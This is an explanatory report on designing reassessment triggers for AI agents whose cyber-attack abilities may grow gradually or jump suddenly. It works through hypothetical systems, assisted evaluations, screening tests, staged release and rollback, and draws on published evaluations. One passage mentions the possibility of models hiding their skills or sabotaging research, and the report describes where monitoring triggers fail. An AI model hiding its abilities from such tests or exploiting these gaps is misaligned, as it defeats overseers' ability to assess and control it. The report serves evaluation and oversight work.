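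OpenAI rated Sol "High" for cyber risk but couldn't rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra. One of the two ways to qualify as Critical is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The scale has so few levels that a change of level doesn't show how much capability increased, but OpenAI separately described the increase as significant.

Both Astra models had a 100% completion rate on Zero Energy, so an operator who tracked only completion would have seen no change between them. But GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

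These costs also limit what testers can establish about a model that fails. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At $168 an attempt, those would cost about $50,000, and they would take much longer than a day even if testers could run 100 at once.

### Releases, budgets and checkpoints

A gap in scores between two releases, like one between two model sizes, doesn't show how suddenly an ability appeared in any one system. If a developer's success rate on an attack rose by one percentage point a week and it released models 30 weeks apart, outsiders would see a jump from zero to 30%.

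Releases by leading developers can give operators of weaker models some warning. AISI found in 2025 that models with publicly available weights trailed the frontier in cyber tests by 6 to 10 months, and it later measured a smaller gap. If the software agent ran on such a model, its operator would have reason to test the next upgrade with particular care after a jump at the frontier. But AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether these models will repeat the jumps seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

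Changes in token budgets also complicate the comparison. On The Last Ones, AISI gave the newest models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o got at most 10 million. Models kept making progress as their budgets grew. For the time horizons, AISI held the budget at 2.5 million tokens to make models comparable, but it notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. A test with a small, fixed budget can therefore increasingly understate what new models could do with a large one. If the monitored metric comes from such a test and the danger is a long attack, L will rise from one generation to the next.

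Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview provide the nearest thing to evidence about a single system. The newer one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the one AISI tested first. It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump notably in later versions of the same model without a new release.

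The completion counts alone don't establish how large this improvement was. Two equally capable checkpoints would produce a difference at least as large as 3 against 6, in the same direction, almost one time in five. In a broader and more convincing comparison, Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, and that the version released to partners in April was much stronger. Some benchmarks were so close to saturation that they hardly distinguished April's Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

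It isn't clear how much training separated the checkpoints, so these results can't show whether the improvement was gradual or abrupt. They do show a weakness in triggers that depend on large increases in inputs. If the second checkpoint had less than four times the effective compute of the first and less than six months of accumulated improvements over it, Anthropic's former numerical trigger wouldn't have required a new comprehensive assessment.

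## Designing triggers that do not rely on smooth change

A drift-based trigger can fail because improvement speeds up near the danger line, or because an ability appears all at once. Two hypothetical systems show why these failures need different remedies. Both systems attempt a ten-step attack that ends if any step fails, and the danger line is a 20% chance of completing it. The operator checks the average success rate over the ten steps every week and reassesses after a 5-point rise.

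In System A, the agent starts with a 70% success rate on every step and gains one percentage point a week. In System B, the agent succeeds 95% of the time on nine steps and never on the tenth. System B's rates stay the same for 12 weeks, then an update in week 13 raises the tenth step to 95%.

| System | Week | Average success per step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 2.8% |
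| A | 5 | 75% | 5.6% |
| A | 10 | 80% | 10.7% |
| A | 15 | 85% | 19.7% |
| A | 16 | 86% | 22.1% |
| B | 0–12 | 85.5% | 0% |
| B | 13 | 95% | 60% |

In System A, the trigger fires in week 5, and the agent crosses the danger line in week 16. Eleven weeks is enough for a month of testing and some time to respond. In System B, the trigger also fires, because the average rises by 9.5 points, but not until the week the agent becomes able to complete 60% of attacks. A smaller trigger step wouldn't help, since the average doesn't move before then.

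### Measuring the steps one by one

The operator could start by replacing general scores, such as the score on a programming test, with probes (short, repeatable tests) of each step of the attack. Probes can reveal a change in one skill that a broad average would hide, but each dangerous capability needs its own probes, and they cover only the attack routes the operator has listed.

How the operator combines the results also matters. Multiplying the ten success rates gives a predicted completion rate, which is in the same units as the danger line. If the operator reassesses after every 5-point rise in that prediction, the alarms for System A come in weeks 8, 12 and 15, so testing becomes more frequent as the prediction approaches the line. For System B, the prediction goes from 0 to 60% in week 13, so the operator could not miss the jump but would get no advance warning of it.

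Partial-credit scoring of this kind takes a lot of preparation. *AutoPenBench* (2024), a set of simulated break-ins, scores an agent by the milestones it reaches. A developer who adds a task must supply the vulnerable system, a reference solution, a list of the commands the agent must execute and a list of the stages those commands belong to. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), in which agents repeat social-science studies, has 3,128 checkpoints for 39 tasks, about 80 per task. PaperBench, a similar test with AI research papers, has 8,316 for 20 papers, according to OpenAI.

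Some milestones are also hard to check automatically. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models (the safety report released with them), OpenAI explained that it could easily tell whether a model had found a randomly generated password, but that it was harder to tell whether the model had run its own code on another machine. OpenAI left some of these difficult milestones out of its analysis. If System B's missing step were among those left out, the average over the other nine would be 95% both before and after the update, and the trigger would never fire.

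A high partial score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is close to finishing a task. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divided 40 problems from hacking competitions into subtasks and tested eight models. OpenAI's o1-preview earned the most partial credit, 46.8%, but solved only 10% of the problems without guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 43.9% and solved 17.5%. An operator therefore needs to know which steps an agent fails as well as how many.

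### Supplying the missing step

In an *assisted evaluation*, testers help an agent past a step it can't do and see whether it completes the rest. If they had supplied System B's missing step by hand at the first assessment, its completion rate would have been

$$0.95^{9} \approx 63\%$$

That is more than three times the danger threshold, 13 weeks before the update. An ordinary test would have shown a completion rate of zero, implying the largest possible safety margin. In System A, supplying one step in week 0 raises completion only from 2.8% to 4.0%, so no single fix could move that agent past the danger threshold.

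In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers used an early version of this method to test Gemini models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al.). On some tasks that an agent couldn't complete alone, a human expert guided it, and the researchers estimated in bits how much information the expert had to supply. Choosing one of eight equally likely actions supplies three bits. An agent that needs three bits of help is much closer to working alone than one that needs a hundred, although both score zero without help.

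In 2025, OpenAI tested models at three fixed levels of help: the goal alone, a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution. One of its practice networks imitated a small online retailer, and the attack required finding an administrator's password, breaking into the web server and stealing data from cloud storage. Later system cards show that the help needed for this attack declined.

| System card | Model | Least help with which it succeeded |
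|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Part of the solution code |
| August 2025 | GPT-5-thinking-mini | A rough plan |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | None |

Anyone who had treated success with solution code as a warning would have had about seven months' notice. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one scenario tested on a series of different models. The last row also counts a single success in 16 attempts as a pass, so it doesn't show that the model was reliable.

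A closer counterpart to System B comes from a scenario in which a model had to work out how a modified program functioned and then exploit it. Earlier models succeeded only when testers gave them the exact memory addresses. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex completed the attack without that help. Testers could correctly tell from the assisted test that earlier models lacked the ability to find the addresses, but they couldn't have used it to predict when a model would acquire that ability.

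Help can also come from a tool. Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general attack plan into the necessary commands. None of six models completed an attack on any of ten simulated networks without it, but with it, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others. This shows that the models could already plan much of an attack that they couldn't carry out. The result doesn't measure the danger to real companies, because the researchers had built some of the tools specifically for these scenarios and the networks had no active defences.

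Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's later finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer needed the custom toolkit for such an attack and could use standard open-source tools. In Anthropic's comparison, the older Sonnet 3.5, given only the standard tools, stopped its attempt while still exploring the network.

It is hard to know what to supply. Supplying each of System B's ten steps in turn would give nine scores of zero and one of 63%. Helping only when an agent gets stuck can take less testing. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test with adventure games, gives a hint after the agent has gone a set number of moves without progress. In one case, an agent still didn't reach the first milestone, which suggests that it lacked more than the information in the hint.

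Testers can also complete each step the agent fails and count how many steps it needs help with. In week 0, System A would need help with an average of three steps per attempt and System B with about 1.5, even though only System A ever finishes without help.

Guidance doesn't always raise a score. In *Cybench*, giving models the subtasks as a series of questions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.5% to 17.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15%. Each model had one attempt at each of 40 problems, so Claude's decline amounts to one problem and could be chance. The questions can also give too much away, as when one asks which file contains a particular weakness and so tells the model that the weakness exists. And testers can't supply a step that they don't know how to do.

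### Acting on the level reached

System B's average stays at 85.5%, but that level is a warning because it is higher than System A's average in week 15, just before System A crosses the danger line. A trigger based on the level reached, as well as on change since the last assessment, would have fired immediately.

The ten-step attack allows a calculation of where to set it. For a given average success rate p̄, completion is highest when all the steps are equally reliable, so

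$$\text{completion} \le \bar{p}^{\,10}$$

A completion rate of 20% therefore requires an average of at least 85.1%. An update that fixes only one step can raise the average by at most 10 points, so any system that such an update could bring to a 20% completion rate must already have an average of about 75% or more. A trigger at 75% would fire for System B at the first assessment and for System A in week 5.

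To allow for updates that fix two steps at once, the operator would have to lower the level to 65%, and System A would be above it from the start. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If the agent tends to succeed at every step in some attempts and fail most steps in others, it can complete more attacks than the formula predicts.

The drawback of a level trigger is that it stays on. It can't show when the missing step will arrive, so the sensible response is to move the system to a stricter routine, such as testing every update before release. If no update ever fixes the missing step, the operator will have to follow that routine indefinitely.

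OpenAI used a level-based rule when it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex. It had set "canary thresholds" on three kinds of cyber test, and it treated the model as High risk because the model passed all of them, although OpenAI couldn't be certain that it had the dangerous capability. A trigger based only on change could easily have missed this possible risk. The model did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on professional hacking problems, and its score for exploiting web applications rose from 87% to 90%. It clearly improved only on practice networks, where it passed 80% of scenarios, up from 53%.

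However, if a trigger requires a pass on all three tests, a model that passes only two stays below the threshold until it gains the last skill, as System B does. Treating two passes as an early warning would give more notice but cause more false alarms. OpenAI did have some warning from the general trend. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) judged GPT-5.2-Codex below the High level for cyber but predicted that models would cross it in the near future.

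A trigger level can also be based on human performance, which avoids having to choose a step size. OpenAI had 12 experts with doctorates answer 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures and took their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for models.

#### Margins and precursors

A wider safety margin is the simplest protection against gradual improvement that is faster than expected. If the operator of System A adds safeguards at 10% completion, it acts in week 10, six weeks before the system reaches the danger line. The drawback is six weeks of restrictions on a system that may not need them yet. For System B, the lower threshold gives no earlier warning, because unaided completion stays at zero until the update. The operator could instead base the margin on how much help the system needs, and treat it as dangerous if it would cross the line when given one step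 of the task.

According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, METR tested the model for three weeks and concluded that certain serious risks were unlikely and would probably remain so after some further development, such as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. An operator can use a margin like this to estimate roughly how much models can change before the conclusion may no longer hold, but the estimate depends on the next improvement being of a familiar kind. METR based its view partly on OpenAI's assurance that there was no particular reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to hide its skills or sabotage research.

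Where researchers know of a reliable precursor, it can add a warning before tests show any change. System B would need a precursor of the missing step. The operator would need many training runs to calibrate this precursor, and it would cover only steps that the agent learns through training. For network attacks, precursors could therefore supplement capability tests but can't yet replace them.

### Tests tied to updates and dates

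Testing every update before release would catch System B in week 13, whatever the monitored metric did. The testers would find a completion rate of 60%, and the operator would hold the update back until safeguards were ready. But testing every update would also delay harmless improvements and urgent security fixes.

Tests on fixed dates are easier to plan, but they can leave an update in use for weeks before it is tested. If the operator tests System B in weeks 4, 8, 12 and 16, the week-13 update is in use for three weeks before the next test. If that test takes four weeks to produce a result, the update is in use for seven weeks before the operator has the result. On average, an update that arrives at a random time in a four-week cycle is in use for two weeks before the next test.

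Fixed dates are still useful because some changes don't come with an update. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends reassessment after model updates, capability jumps that continuous testing detects, changes in where or how the system is deployed, and new information about threats. New threat information can matter even if the agent stays the same. If someone publishes a working method for System B's missing step and the agent can look it up, the agent may suddenly be able to complete the attack.

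Saved notes are hard to manage because an agent may write hundreds of them between two updates. The operator could keep new notes in a separate store, then test them and add them to the agent's working memory once a week, like any other update. This would slow the agent's learning, since a lesson from Monday's job might not be available until the following week.

Each new version should be compared with the last one that had a full assessment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparisons between versions among the evidence for systems that keep changing. But if the operator of System A compared each weekly version only with the one before, the operator would never see completion rise by more than 2.4 points at a time, even in the week it crossed the danger line.

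Even a test before release can come late. According to OpenAI's summary, METR pointed out that if it had found significant risks in GPT-5, the best time to introduce safeguards would already have passed. A developer may use a model internally before releasing it, so testing for the most serious capabilities during training also makes sense.

### Whether an operator can afford to test every update

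One objection is that nobody has time to run this many tests. METR spent 15 days evaluating o3 and o4-mini and three weeks evaluating GPT-5. If an operator released an update every week and each needed a three-week evaluation, three evaluations would be under way at any time. The testers would be under pressure to cut corners, as Anthropic's were under its 2023 policy.

An operator can reduce the number of tests by combining four weekly updates into one monthly release. In System B, the fix from week 13 would then wait until week 16, when the other three updates were ready and the combined release had passed its test. Customers would get useful improvements up to three weeks late, but no untested version would reach them.

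The other reply is to run a quick screening test on every update and a full assessment only when the screening test finds something. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar division for robots. Minor changes get targeted tests of the functions they might affect, while changes to core behaviour or physical authority may require a new evaluation of the whole system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also calls for continuous monitoring that feeds into periodic reassessment, so that a system that keeps learning doesn't need full recertification after every change. It presents this approach as still to be worked out.

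Deciding in advance which changes are minor is risky. System B's update, for example, might be a small correction to how the agent reads one kind of error message. It's safer to screen every update and use the result to decide how much more testing to do.

Suppose a whole attempt costs $50 and takes eight hours, as in the earlier illustration, and one step costs $5 and takes 48 minutes. Testers can run 100 attempts at once.

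| Test | Attempts | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten steps, 20 times | 200 | $1,000 | About 1.6 hours |
| The whole attack | 14 | $700 | 8 hours |
Together, these tests make a screen that could run overnight for $1,700. Fourteen whole attempts sound like very few, but an agent at the danger line succeeds 20% of the time, so the chance that all 14 fail is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. These attempts also give the agent a chance to find a route that isn't on the list of steps.

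For System B, the rule could require a full assessment after any success on a step the agent had never completed. After the update in week 13, the agent would complete that step about 19 times out of 20. Even a smaller improvement would be hard to miss. The agent's success rate on the missing step has to reach about 32% for the whole attack to reach the danger line, and at that rate the chance of 20 failures in a row is about 1 in 2,000.

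The screen is worse at detecting System A's slow improvement. With 200 attempts, the average success rate has a sampling error of about 3 points, so one week's result can't reliably show a 5-point rise. But slow change gives the operator time to combine results. Four weekly screens contain 800 attempts, which halves the error, and the scheduled full assessments provide a further check. A small test can detect a sudden large gain more easily, provided it includes the right task and is run before release.

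A year of weekly screens for this one attack would cost about $88,000, excluding the cost of building the practice network and defining the steps. The operator would also need separate screens for other dangerous capabilities, and some of those screens are much harder to automate. A computer can check whether an agent has stolen a file, and it can mark written questions about laboratory procedures, but it can't cheaply establish whether a novice could carry out those procedures with the agent's help.

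The more serious weakness is that a limited screen may draw out less of the agent's ability than a real attacker would, as happens when AISI limits the tokens on its short cyber tasks. An operator can check for this by running the screen alongside each full assessment. If the full assessment finds an ability that the screen missed, the operator needs to give the screen a larger budget or better tools, or use an assisted version. Until the operator has made this comparison several times, a screen that finds nothing is rather weak evidence.

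### Limiting exposure after a miss

Some dangerous updates will pass every test, so the operator also has to limit exposure to new updates. Suppose 100 companies use System B, and the operator relies on a test every four weeks. If all of them get the week-13 update immediately, the exposure by week 16 is 300 company-weeks. If five companies get it first and the rest wait for the test, the exposure is 15 company-weeks. The drawback is that the other 95 companies get the improvement three weeks later.

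This 95% reduction assumes that harm grows with the number of users. If one malicious customer could do most of the damage, the benefit depends on whether that customer is among the first five, and someone planning an attack has good reason to apply early. The first users should therefore be organisations that the operator knows and can monitor. In December 2025, OpenAI was running a pilot of this kind that gave trusted users access for cyber defence. The first stage also needs a test or close monitoring, since otherwise a staged release only postpones the full exposure.

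Operators should have a response ready before a test or an incident reveals a problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that predict and control physical environments, lists four options: stop further learning, return to an earlier version, restrict what the system may do, or require human review. It also warns that a system's success in adapting to new conditions is no evidence that it is still safe. For System B, returning to the week-12 version would bring completion back to zero, while removing the agent's access to sensitive networks would let the operator keep the update's other benefits.

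Rollback is harder for an agent with memory. If the missing step came from a saved note, restoring the old model would leave the ability in place. The operator has to save the model, notes, tools and permissions together as one version, and restore all of them in every copy of the agent that shares the same memory. Restoring that version also erases any useful lessons the agent has learned since it was saved. Rollback can't undo an attack that has already happened, and it doesn't work if the developer has published the model for download, because people who have downloaded it can keep using their copies.
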